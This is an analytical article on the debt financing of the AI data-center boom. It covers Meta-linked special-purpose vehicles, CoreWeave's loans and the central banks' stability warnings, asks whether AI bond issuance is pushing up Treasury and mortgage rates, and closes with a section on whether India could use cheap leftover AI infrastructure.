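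Habib still saw no need to change any ratings. The hyperscalers' bonds had been falling, but S&P takes a longer view than the market and did not think its ratings were badly out of line. It would reconsider if the companies raised their spending much further or if competition began to hurt their revenue. This position is reasonable for Alphabet or Microsoft, which could absorb large surprises, but less reasonable for Oracle, which is one notch above junk.

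Beignet's bonds are also hard for outsiders to follow. Beignet sold them only to large institutions and does not have to file annual reports with the US securities regulator. The bonds are not in Bloomberg's main bond indexes, so index funds don't have to own them, which limits one way for losses to spread. But fewer analysts are likely to notice if something goes wrong.

### One customer behind many loans

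Meta also owns 20% of a data-center venture in El Paso, Texas, and funds run by the investment firm BlackRock own the rest. The project's vehicle, Sopaipilla, borrowed about $12.5 billion from bond investors. After S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative in October, the outlooks for Beignet and Sopaipilla became negative too, Schmedders reports, because S&P had become less sure of Meta as a tenant, though nothing had gone wrong at either building site.

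Other borrowers depend on Meta too. CoreWeave has an $8.5 billion loan that is reportedly secured by contracts with Meta, and in late November it was arranging another loan of about $4.5 billion, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The table adds up the debts.

| Borrower | Amount | What Meta provides |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet | $27.3 billion | Rent for Hyperion and a residual value guarantee |
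| Sopaipilla | About $12.5 billion | Support for the El Paso campus |
| CoreWeave, March 2026 loan | $8.5 billion | Payments for computing capacity |
| CoreWeave, planned loan | About $4.5 billion | Payments for computing capacity |
| Total | About $53 billion | |

This is more than twice the $25 billion of ordinary bonds that Meta itself had sold in 2026, by Brill's count, and the table is surely incomplete. A pension fund could own Meta's bonds directly, Beignet's through a bond fund and a CoreWeave loan through a private credit fund. Its managers might think of these as a technology investment, a property investment and a loan to a small company, but all three would probably lose value if Meta's finances worsened.

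Trouble could spread even if no tenant missed a payment. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that hyperscalers own many of their data centers, so if they needed less computing they might keep using those and give up the rented ones. Suppose a company owns six data centers and rents four. If its needs fall by 20%, it can give up two, and if both are rented, its landlords lose half their rent. At a coverage ratio of 1.12, the landlords could not pay their lenders without guarantees or new tenants.

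Long leases would slow this down, because tenants can usually leave only on certain dates. But the prices of bonds and shares would fall as soon as investors expected tenants to leave. Developers could then find it hard to borrow for new projects or replace old loans, as Schmedders argues.

Shares in companies that own data centers already offer investors less protection when the stock market falls. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that their beta, the percentage they tend to move when the whole market moves by 1%, rose from about 0.5 to about 1 by the end of 2025. If the market fell by 10%, an investor would once have expected these shares to lose about 5% and would now expect a loss of about 10%. The shares have also become as closely tied to non-AI shares as to AI shares, so a fall in one part of the market is more likely to affect them.

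A developer with a strong tenant may still have to offer bond investors large concessions. CleanSpark, which is building a data center for Meta, did so in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta was a good customer, but investors also had to trust CleanSpark to finish the building.

### CoreWeave's loans and its customers

CoreWeave, which relied on Microsoft for most of its 2025 revenue, has much less money to fall back on than Meta. It typically sets up a separate borrower for each large loan and pledges the chips and specific customer contracts to the lenders.

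Those lenders care much more about the customer than about the chips. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, compares the interest on several of CoreWeave's loans. Each rate is a margin above SOFR, a benchmark for short-term borrowing in dollars:

- A loan backed by one hyperscaler's contract, with an investment-grade rating, cost 2.25 percentage points over SOFR.
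- A loan backed by two customers without investment-grade ratings cost 4.5 points.
- A loan backed by three-year contracts, which CoreWeave might have to replace with new ones, cost 5.5 points.

The chips were similar in each case. If CoreWeave borrowed the full $2.6 billion of the last loan, its rate, 3.25 percentage points above that of the cheapest, would add about $85 million a year in interest.

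CoreWeave arranged that loan in August. It runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average only three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If CoreWeave repaid the loan in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. Lenders protected themselves by financing only 70% of the cost of the chips and getting a guarantee from CoreWeave as a whole, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The guarantee helps if one contract goes badly, but it would help much less if all of CoreWeave were in trouble.

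Even a loan backed by a company like Meta carries some of CoreWeave's risk. The customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing capacity it promised, and a late data center could delay the payments. CoreWeave's planned loan, which relies on one contract, would yield 7% to 7.5%. It would cover more than 90% of the equipment's cost, leaving little room for such delays.

The rise in CoreWeave's five-year bond yield to a distressed 15% in October meant large losses for existing bondholders. A bond paying 10% interest that was worth its full face value in July would have lost about 17% of its price. Jones reported that the debt of other AI infrastructure companies also weakened that month because investors thought the companies were borrowing too aggressively.

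The losses are serious for CoreWeave's lenders, but many of them hold only a small part of the debt. The Fidelity Convertible Securities Fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave bonds in August, or 1.6% of its portfolio. A 17% loss on those bonds would reduce the fund's value by less than 0.3%. Private credit funds may have lent larger shares of their money. A group that included Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ lent CoreWeave $7.5 billion two years ago.

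Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity is worth $6.3 billion, according to Chicago Booth. That equals about 13% of CoreWeave's debt, or seven months of revenue at the second-quarter rate. It could keep CoreWeave going if a medium-sized customer left, but it could not replace Microsoft's revenue for long. The promise also ties Nvidia more closely to its customers, because if demand for computing fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have to buy time on chips it had already sold.

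Van Nieuwerburgh considers neoclouds the weakest link in the credit chain. If they failed, lenders might lose a lot even if stronger companies bought their sites, because a buyer who knows the seller is desperate has no reason to pay enough to cover the debt.

### The central banks' warnings in November

The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on November 26. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee thought this was tying markets around the world more closely together and making stress in one area increasingly likely to spread to another.

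"Circular" describes arrangements in which AI companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. For example, OpenAI has promised to buy computing from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI. If OpenAI grew more slowly than planned, all three companies and Oracle's lenders might suffer.

The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance. That share would not threaten the market by itself. The committee was more concerned that several problems could occur at once, since governments are already heavily indebted and higher interest rates have weakened some households and businesses.

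The European Central Bank gave a similar warning the same month. According to Schmedders, it said that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together. If investors lost confidence in the boom, several kinds of investment could lose value at once, and investors might stop funding new projects.

Neither warning means that a crisis has begun. The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the UK financial system had coped well. It cited a recent case outside AI in which heavily indebted hedge funds sold French government bonds and helped push up French yields, but the trouble did not spread far.

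By mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of stock market value since June, and neocloud bonds had fallen sharply. But the hyperscalers kept selling tens of billions of dollars of bonds. These events are good evidence that investors can lose a lot on AI without a general credit crisis. They are weaker evidence about the danger Schmedders describes, because the big tenants did not cut their spending. Most of the vehicles that depend on those tenants will be fine as long as the tenants keep building and paying rent.

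### Why the damage might stay contained

Most of the hidden obligations belong to companies with very strong finances. Moody's, which warned about $1.2 trillion of commitments, also said that hyperscalers have some of the most robust balance sheets in the corporate world. Their guarantees shift losses to the companies best able to cover them. If Hyperion lost half its value, Meta would probably cover the loss from its advertising revenue, and bondholders might lose nothing.

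Van Nieuwerburgh also sets out the optimists' case. In March, data centers had record-low vacancy and rents were rising quickly. Developers mostly build for tenants who have already signed leases, so few buildings should sit empty. If one tenant left, others might want the space, because many companies can use computing capacity.

The last argument is the least convincing for a campus like Hyperion. Developers design many of these sites for one tenant and often choose remote places with plenty of power. These places suit AI training but are often too far from users for services that have to respond quickly. To replace Meta, another company would have to want a very large campus in rural Louisiana just after Meta had decided to leave it.

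The guarantees also limit the damage only partly, because they move risk from the vehicles' lenders to the hyperscalers, and several could come due together in a downturn. Meta can manage the vehicles' combined debt of about $40 billion. A similar guarantee from Oracle would be worth much less, because its future leases already come to nearly ten times its EBITDA.

### How AI debt compares with 2000 and 2008

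Relative to the economy, the AI boom is much larger than the telecom boom that ended in the early 2000s. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that US AI construction will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 through 2032. According to 许, investment in the internet and fiber optics averaged about 1.1%. A given percentage cut in AI spending would therefore remove more than three times as large a share of GDP as the same percentage cut in telecom spending would have.

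Many telecom companies had little income apart from the networks they were building, so they defaulted when customers failed to appear. The four richest hyperscalers can rely on income from their older businesses. The neoclouds look more like the telecom companies, since they depend almost entirely on new capacity and have borrowed heavily to build it.

Before the 2008 crisis, some investment banks held assets worth about 30 times their own capital, so a fall of a little over 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out that capital. Beignet's assets are worth about ten times its owners' stake, so it would take a fall of 10% to wipe out that stake. The banks also relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew from one day to the next, whereas Beignet's bondholders cannot ask for their money back early. A fall in the price of its bonds would therefore not force Beignet to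 sell anything.

Some AI debt comes due sooner. In November 2025, the researcher Advait Arun worried about how much of the industry's debt would soon need refinancing. Six months later, PREA, an association of real estate investors, said this danger had receded. That was an improvement, because a borrower that must replace a loan during a panic can fail even if its business is sound. The developers and neoclouds that still have to refinance remain exposed to this risk.

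The behavior of some lenders resembles 2008 more closely. A bank that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it, and many banks sold poor mortgages to investors before the crisis. Gete and Mercader (2026) find patterns in data-center mortgages that are consistent with the same problem. They note that the buildings are specialized, that outside investors know much less than the lender, and that there has been no earlier wave of defaults to show how risky such loans are. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this early evidence, and mortgages are only a small part of AI debt.

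How far trouble spreads would also depend on who takes the losses. Van Nieuwerburgh's slides list pension funds, bond funds and private credit funds among the main investors. Many of these funds borrow little, so they could lose money without failing. Banks are more dangerous holders, because they have little capital relative to their assets and the rest of the economy relies on them for loans.

Estimates of the banks' share are rough. 许 reports that about $1.4 trillion of debt has gone into off-balance-sheet and related structures, and that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. Chicago Booth's figures are much smaller, at about $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans secured by chips and similar equipment. The larger total must therefore cover many other loans, perhaps including ordinary bank lending to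 developers. If banks do hold about half of it, losses on AI could reach the banking system even though private funds appear to be doing much of the lending.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call AI construction a systemic risk like past credit booms, but wants better information to tell whether it is becoming one. Companies would disclose their rights to end leases and the guarantees they have given, and regulators would trace who owns each vehicle's debt. An insurer could then see how much of its portfolio depends on Meta before S&P next changes Meta's rating.

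## Does AI borrowing raise interest rates for everyone else?

The average rate on a 30-year US mortgage was 7.21% in early December 2026, up from 6.19% a year earlier, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). On a $400,000 loan, the increase adds about $270 to the monthly payment. Some economists blame AI borrowing for part of the increase. They argue that companies are selling so many bonds that the US government has to offer a higher yield on its own bonds, which makes mortgages and other loans more expensive.

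The claim that AI borrowing raises interest rates for everyone else is much stronger than the claim that AI companies pay wider spreads. A 40-basis-point increase in Meta's spread makes borrowing more expensive for Meta but not for a home buyer, while the same increase in the Treasury yield makes it more expensive for both. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Continue Higher Despite Steady Bond Market* explains that mortgage bonds nearly always move in the same direction as five- to ten-year Treasuries and by a similar proportion.

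The market strategist Ed Yardeni treats narrow spreads as evidence that AI borrowing has raised Treasury yields. A flood of corporate bonds would normally widen spreads, he argues, and because they barely moved, Treasury yields rose instead (Ma 2026, *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*). But cause and effect could run the other way. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* attributes the narrow spreads to investors who care about total yield and buy corporate bonds because Treasury yields are already high.

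### Who blames AI, and with what numbers

Experts were still debating in mid-November whether AI borrowing raises interest rates for everyone else, as insurers and pension funds bought more of the technology companies' debt, according to Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh had already said in September that competition for capital "partly explains the increase in yields", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. Warsh also named economic growth and the Iran war, but not the federal deficit, which most bond investors consider the main cause.

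Two investment professionals made a similar case in an October AFP report carried by The Straits Times. Mark Malek of Siebert Financial said that an investor who would once have bought a Treasury bond might now buy a Microsoft bond. Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, which advises on raising funds, estimated that AI accounts for 25% of all corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years earlier. Della Fave did not expect yields to fall dramatically even if the war and the oil market settled down.

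AFP reported that technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in the nine months since January 2026. Summaries attached to the article wrongly give the period as "in 2024" and "since 2024". The count that reached $599 billion by late November implies roughly $475 billion for January through September, close to AFP's figure. Adding the $226 billion from 2025 would bring the total to about $700 billion, so "since 2024" cannot be right. AFP also seems to present Goldman Sachs' $1.2 trillion forecast for 2027 as borrowing, but the bank was forecasting capex.

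On the other side, PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* uses data up to late May to divide a 51-basis-point rise in the ten-year Treasury yield into two parts. Investors' expectations of higher short-term rates account for 38 basis points. The other 13 come from the term premium, the extra yield investors want for committing their money for ten years instead of making a series of short loans. A surplus of long-term bonds should mainly raise the term premium, so on these figures AI bonds and everything else that affects the premium together explain only about a quarter of the rise.

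PIMCO's estimate depends on a statistical model because nobody can observe the term premium directly. It also covers only the period before the heavy bond sales of June and November.

### When investors buy Alphabet's bonds instead of Treasuries

An insurer that owes a payment in 30 years can buy a 30-year bond from the Treasury or from Alphabet to cover it. Technology companies used to sell few bonds that long, but now they sell many. Some insurers will choose these bonds for their higher yield, and the government has to find other buyers for its own. One analyst quoted in Semafor's *US bond yields face pressure* (2026) said such lenders have "a wider menu of options".

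If many investors were switching, their Treasury holdings would fall as their corporate bond holdings rose, and auctions of long Treasuries would attract weaker bids. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand*, published in the summer, finds some of this shift in the holdings the bank tracks. Banks and broker-dealers cut their Treasuries by 12% and increased their investment-grade corporate bonds by 9%. Pension funds, endowments and similar owners also cut their Treasuries but were the only group that did not add corporate bonds, which fits poorly with the usual account that pension funds are swapping one for the other.

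Purchases by foreign investors are better evidence. Over 12 months, private investors abroad bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). But the $390 billion includes corporate bonds of every kind, and these investors were still adding to their Treasury holdings.

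Demand at government bond auctions has weakened only a little. Since April, the government has sold 30-year bonds at slightly higher yields than traders expected just before each auction. The number of bids per bond has slipped, but BNY considers it within the historical range. Pound Sterling Live reports that the Swiss bank Julius Baer also found auctions were going smoothly, although buyers had become more sensitive to price.

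Investors' switch from Treasuries to corporate bonds also has limits. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that the corporate market is not deep enough for investors to leave Treasuries altogether, and that institutions typically restrict their credit risk. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that hyperscalers' spreads have been rising toward ordinary investment-grade levels, which makes their bonds less like Treasuries and less direct competitors to them. The switch could keep yields somewhat higher for years, but it is likely to add less pressure as investors reach their limits.

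### More long-term debt for everyone to hold

Even investors who never choose between Alphabet bonds and Treasuries have to hold more long-term debt in total. This exposes them to more interest-rate risk, so they may want a higher yield on all long bonds.

Economists compare bonds of different lengths by converting them to ten-year equivalents. A 30-year bond has about twice the duration of a ten-year bond, so $10 billion of 30-year bonds carries about as much interest-rate risk as $20 billion of ten-year bonds.

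*How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, a February analysis by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that $300 billion of AI bonds in 2026 could add as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents, or about an eighth as much as Treasury issuance. At JPMorgan's latest count of $368 billion, the same calculation gives about 15%. Ramaswamy gave that figure in June, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

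Bond sales understate how much long-term interest-rate risk AI borrowing adds to the market, because AI companies also use interest-rate swaps. Private lenders usually want a floating rate, while data center owners want a fixed one. An owner can borrow at a floating rate, then agree to pay a bank a fixed rate in exchange for floating payments. Whoever is on the other side of the swap then bears the same kind of risk as the owner of a long bond. De Vere and colleagues cite market participants who estimate that these swaps added as much risk as $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025. By comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in a year, along with many other bonds.

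AI companies may also displace banks, which sold much of the investment-grade debt in 2025. Banks tend to swap their fixed payments for floating ones, which passes long-term risk from the Treasury market to the buyers of bank bonds. Hyperscalers keep their fixed payments, so if a $10 billion Meta bond replaces $10 billion of bank bonds, the amount of debt sold stays the same but other investors must hold more long-term risk.

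If extra long-term supply were raising the term premium, the 30-year Treasury yield should rise relative to the ten-year yield when the premium goes up. If much of that supply came from swaps, long-term swap rates should also rise relative to Treasury yields. De Vere and colleagues found the first pattern with all three of their measures of the term premium, and the second with two. This is the most careful evidence that AI borrowing has reached the Treasury market, but they call it only "indicative" and do not estimate how many basis points the borrowing added to yields.

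The effect would last as long as investors had to hold the bonds, in many cases for decades, and it could grow. PIMCO notes that the average duration of the main US bond indexes is still well below its post-pandemic peak, so the market has not yet absorbed all the long-term debt that a sustained boom could produce.

### Selling Treasuries as a hedge

A company that plans to sell $10 billion of ten-year bonds next week will pay an extra $20 million a year if yields rise by 20 basis points before then. To protect itself, it can borrow Treasuries through a bank and sell them now. If yields rise, Treasury prices fall, and the company buys the Treasuries back for about $156 million less than it received. This gain roughly offsets ten years of higher interest.

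These hedges would push Treasury yields up shortly before a big corporate debt sale and back down once the company closed its position. The Bank for International Settlements found a brief rise of 1.5 basis points in the term premium, which fits this pattern. But it studied news about AI financing, not hedges, so other trades may have caused the rise. Either way, a two-day effect of that size cannot explain why mortgages became so much more expensive in a year.

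Bond dealers' hedges can last longer. BNY explains that when banks buy corporate bonds, they often sell Treasuries of the same maturity to earn the spread without betting on interest rates. This may be one reason the banks in its data held fewer Treasuries and more corporate bonds. The pressure on Treasuries lasts as long as the banks keep the position, and may end when they sell the corporate bonds to a pension fund that does not hedge.

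### Higher demand for investment

AI could also raise the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If companies want to invest much more and households do not save more, borrowers must compete for the available savings. Tony Rodriguez of the fund manager Nuveen told Axios that the greater demand for capital was raising rates "for everybody globally".

This channel depends on how much the companies invest, not on how much they borrow. If Microsoft spends $10 billion of its cash on chips, it may have to sell Treasury bills, and the government then needs another lender. JPMorgan expects the companies' own cash to replace AI bonds over the next five years. That might narrow corporate spreads without lowering mortgage rates much.

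If AI borrowing is raising interest rates, real yields should rise while inflation expectations stay stable, and the rise should persist between bond sales. Jonathan Hill of the bank Barclays saw that pattern in the spring, according to BNN Bloomberg. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting describe it again. Treasury yields had risen 25 to 30 basis points because of higher real yields, while investors' longer-term inflation expectations were stable. But by then investors were sure the Fed would raise its policy rate by September, which would have lifted real yields even without AI.

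*Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) objects that there is no fixed pool of savings to compete for, because banks create deposits when they lend. This is correct and weakens the simplest version of the argument. But when inflation is above the Fed's target, extra spending that banks finance with new money gives the Fed a reason to raise interest rates. In September, Warsh cited strong capital investment as a sign that the economy was strengthening. Some of the 38 basis points that PIMCO attributes to rate expectations may therefore come from the AI boom.

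This could be the largest of the effects and last as long as investment stays high, but it is the hardest to measure. Warsh also expects AI to eventually expand the economy's capacity and lower inflation, which would allow the Fed to cut its rate. The real rate could still remain high if AI kept creating profitable projects for businesses.

### The Fed, oil and government deficits

The Federal Reserve (2026) held its policy rate steady in July by a vote of 9 to 3, when inflation was already above its 2% target. On September 16 it raised the rate by a quarter point to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase in three years. By December 1 markets fully expected another quarter-point increase on December 9, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

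The two-year Treasury yielded 4.77% that day and the ten-year yielded 4.98%. The two-year yield mostly reflects what investors expect the Fed to do, while a surplus of long-term bonds should push the ten-year yield well above it. A gap of only 21 basis points suggests that expectations about the Fed explain much more of the ten-year yield than the supply of long-term bonds does.

Those expectations changed largely because of the war. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's May *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* (2026) says oil prices had risen nearly 80% since the start of the year. Before the conflict, investors had expected central banks to hold or cut rates through the end of 2026. In August, the committee wrote that the war and energy prices were still the main influence on markets.

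Oil also explains only some of the moves in mortgage rates. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Jump Higher*, from December 1, reports that oil prices and mortgage rates moved together reliably for much of 2026 but not in the previous two months. Economic data can matter more on a given day. After a report that employers had unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs in November, the average mortgage rate fell 7 basis points, according to the site's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*. That is almost five times as much as the term premium moved in the AI study.

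TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* says AI bonds add to the pressure on long-term yields but gives more weight to government deficits, persistent inflation and the loss of Japanese buyers, who can now earn attractive yields at home. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* cites uncertainty about economic policy as another factor, including the Treasury's unusual plan to manage long-term rates.

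The timing of AI bond sales also suggests that they are not the main cause of higher yields. Sales fell sharply between June and September, yet the ten-year yield passed 5% in mid-September and reached a 24-year high of 5.365% on October 7, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall in Asian Trade; Wednesday's Fed Decision, Comments Awaited* (2026). Sales were heavy in November, but the yield ended the month about where it began, at a little over 4.9%. This evidence is not decisive, because investors may react to expected sales before they happen, and the fall in technology shares on November 5 probably increased demand for Treasuries.

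The rise in European yields is also hard to attribute to AI borrowing. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) reports that in late November the German ten-year yield was 3.28% and the British one 5.20%, both rising, and cites higher oil prices. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, found no sign by August that AI borrowing had raised euro-area government yields. Demand for European companies' bonds had also held up, though some of those companies avoided selling bonds on the same days as a hyperscaler.

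### AI bonds compared with government borrowing

The U.S. Treasury (2026) collected $4.151 trillion and spent $5.518 trillion in the first nine months of its financial year, which began in October 2025. The resulting deficit of $1.367 trillion roughly equals the government's net borrowing. The table compares this deficit with two counts of AI debt, which do not subtract repayments.

| | Total | Monthly average | Change |
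|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deficit, October 2025 to June 2026 | $1.367 trillion | $152 billion | Up $29 billion from the same months a year earlier |
| AI-related debt worldwide, January to November 29, 2026 | $599 billion | $54 billion | Up $373 billion from all of 2025 |
| JPMorgan's count of high-grade AI bonds, 2026 | $368 billion | $31 billion | – |

The government is borrowing about five times as much as AI companies raise in the high-grade market, and almost three times as much as they raise in all the markets in the wider count. The Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market, according to ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, which cites the Financial Times.

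But AI debt has increased much more than the deficit, which was slightly smaller relative to the economy than a year before. The government borrowed $601 billion in the last three months of 2025, $110 billion less than a year earlier, partly because of tariff revenue, according to GlobeSt's *Corporate bond boom puts pressure on Treasuries and could push rates higher* (2026). Deficits can therefore better explain why yields are high than why they rose so much in 2026, unless investors became more worried about future deficits. This is the best argument for taking AI seriously as a cause, even though the companies borrow much less than the government.

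### How much AI might add to a mortgage

No central-bank or academic study from 2025 or 2026 isolates the total effect of AI borrowing on Treasury yields. The Bank for International Settlements measured the reaction to news over a few days, and the Dallas economists measured supply but did not estimate how much it changed yields. The Fed has set up an internal task force on AI and monetary policy, which should report by the end of December.

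Studies of the Fed's bond purchases after the 2008 crisis typically found that buying $600 billion of bonds lowered the ten-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points. The US economy has since roughly doubled in dollar terms, so the same effect would now take about $1.3 trillion of purchases. If selling bonds raises yields as much as buying them lowers yields, the $360 billion of ten-year equivalents from the Dallas analysis would add roughly 4 to 7 basis points. With JPMorgan's higher count of AI bonds, the estimate rises to 5 to 9 basis points.

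The ten-year yield rose by about 90 basis points in the year to December, so the supply of AI bonds probably explains less than a tenth of the increase. An effect of 10 basis points would account for about $27 of the $270 increase in the monthly payment on a $400,000 mortgage. This estimate leaves out swaps and any effect on the real interest rate, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

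The same increase would reach other borrowers whose lenders base their rates on Treasury yields. Commercial property owners have often tried to borrow just before the Fed raises its rate or just after it cuts. GlobeSt's *AI bond boom is quietly raising CRE borrowing costs* (2026) reports DuComb-Festor's argument that this timing will work less well if the supply of long-term bonds keeps yields high whatever the Fed does.

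Hill and Ma describe a possible feedback loop in which higher yields raise the government's interest bill, the government borrows more to pay it, and the extra borrowing raises yields again. AI's direct contribution is probably small. The government owes investors about $31 trillion, according to Semafor, so an extra 10 basis points would add about $31 billion a year to its interest bill once it had refinanced all its existing debt. That is under 2% of the current deficit. The loop would be more dangerous if yields stayed near 5% for other reasons, and Fitch expects the ten-year yield to be 4.8% at the end of 2027.

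## Mint's argument that India should plan for cheap infrastructure after the boom

The Indian business newspaper Mint argued in November 2026 that India should plan to use cheap infrastructure left over from the AI boom. But *Investors beware* (2026), an opinion piece Mint published in June, questions whether AI will leave assets that people can use for decades after the companies go bust, as railways and dotcoms did.

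The general argument is that investors can lose money on an asset that remains useful. Suppose a developer puts in $1 billion and borrows $9 billion to build a data center. The tenant leaves, the developer defaults, and the lenders sell the site for $4 billion. The developer has lost $1 billion and the lenders $5 billion. To earn a 10% return, the developer needed $1 billion a year after running costs, but the new owner needs only $400 million and can charge much less for computing.

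The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, calls this a "productive bubble" in *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) and considers the infrastructure highly likely to outlast the companies funding it. AlgorithmWatch is less sure, and asks in *Maybe there is no AI bubble* whether the data centers will end up like the world's decaying Olympic stadiums.

Computing could also become cheap without a bust. Hindustan Times' *How the AI Boom Ends* (2026) predicts that demand will hold up but prices will start to fall "by factors of 10".

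### What cheap bandwidth did for India

Between 1998 and 2000, telecom companies spent over $100 billion laying fiber-optic cable across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). A US network paid roughly $1,200 a month for each megabit per second of internet connection in 1998, $400 in 2001 and $75 in 2005. Prices fell by about 31% a year before the bust and 34% a year after it, so customers were benefiting before most of the owners failed.

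In 2004 VSNL, an Indian telecom company controlled by the Tata group, agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea cable network that had cost the conglomerate Tyco more than $2 billion. The cables were a few years old and had perhaps two decades of use left. The purchase is probably the closest precedent for Mint's proposal.

It is harder to show how much cheap bandwidth helped India's software and outsourcing firms. According to NASSCOM, the industry's trade association, software and service exports rose from about $6 billion in the year to March 2001 to about $18 billion four years later, or roughly 30% a year. But they had grown by about 50% a year in the previous five years, when bandwidth cost far more, so the glut did not start the boom. Growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger, so the glut may still have helped, especially call centers, which need many international lines. The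 Quint's *To Win in the Kingdom of AI* credits both new cables and satellite links and young engineers who cost a tiny fraction of what their Western peers did.

Cheap AI may not help the same firms that cheap bandwidth did. Bandwidth let an Indian programmer sell work to an American bank, but AI can do some of that work. The Pioneer's *Silicon Valley is spending $700 billion on AI* argues that the American investments are designed to automate the entry-level coding, testing and back-office tasks that India exports, and reports that major employers are already hiring fewer graduates in bulk. Rhodium Group, a US research firm, is more hopeful in its October report *Hyperscaler Heaven*, because Indian IT firms also install AI for companies around the world and their engineers cost less. Lower AI prices would probably hurt firms that bill by the hour for routine code and help those paid to make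 AI work inside a client's business.

### Which assets would last

The parts of a data center age at very different rates. The lifetimes in this table are rough.

| Asset | Useful life | What India could do with it after an American bust |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 30 years or more | Rent computing in it from a distance |
| Grid connection | 30 to 40 years | Nothing directly |
| Fiber-optic cable | About 25 years | Reach distant data centers |
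| AI chips | 3 to 6 years | Rent them from a distance, or buy and move them |

Nvidia aims to release a new chip design every 12 months, which could make chips obsolete in three years instead of five, according to the investor Tunguz. IMA India, a business research firm, contrasts chips with warehouses, which are still usable ten years after construction.

Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of JPMorgan's estimate of the cost per gigawatt, so only about a third of the money buys things that last for decades. *Beware the Debt-Fuelled AI Boom* (Sridharan, 2026) compares Goldman Sachs' forecast of $5.3 trillion of AI spending by 2030 with the US interstate highways, which cost $600 billion in today's money over 35 years. A third of the AI spending would be about $1.8 trillion, or three times the cost of the highways.

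But most of this infrastructure would be in the United States. Fierce Network's *America's AI bubble consolation prize* predicts that long-term value will move from software to physical infrastructure, and says the boom could help rebuild America's industrial foundations in this way. An Indian company can use a substation in Texas only by renting computing from the owner of the data center next to it.

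A buyer of used chips also has much less time to use its purchase than VSNL had. Suppose a neocloud buys chips in 2027 and fails in 2029, and its lenders take a year to sell them. The buyer gets two years of use if the chips last five years, and almost none if they last three.

An "obsolete" chip can still be useful. Suppose an old chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the chip costs 10 cents an hour to run. A new chip does four times the work on two kilowatts but costs $40,000. Spread over five years of constant use, its price and electricity come to about $1.11 an hour, or 28 cents for the amount of work the old chip does. On these assumptions, an old chip with two years left would be worth up to about $3,100, before the cost of shipping and housing it. That is less than a tenth of the price of a new one.

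Used chips are less attractive where electricity is scarce, because new chips do twice as much with each kilowatt. India has both shortages and surpluses of electricity. According to Rhodium, the grid could not carry 11% of the country's solar generation in the second quarter of 2026, over 8,100 gigawatt-hours. That averages 3.7 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all India's data centers. Used chips near the solar farms might make sense, since a cheap chip sitting idle at night wastes less money than an expensive one. However, most customers want computing at all hours, and Rhodium expects the additional power for that to cost more.

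### Could American data centers serve India?

American data centers can already serve users in India for many purposes. Mumbai is about 13,000 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the round trip for a question and its answer takes at least 0.13 seconds, and in practice perhaps 0.2 or more. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to write a paragraph would hardly notice. The delay is more awkward in a spoken conversation and unacceptable for controlling a fast machine.

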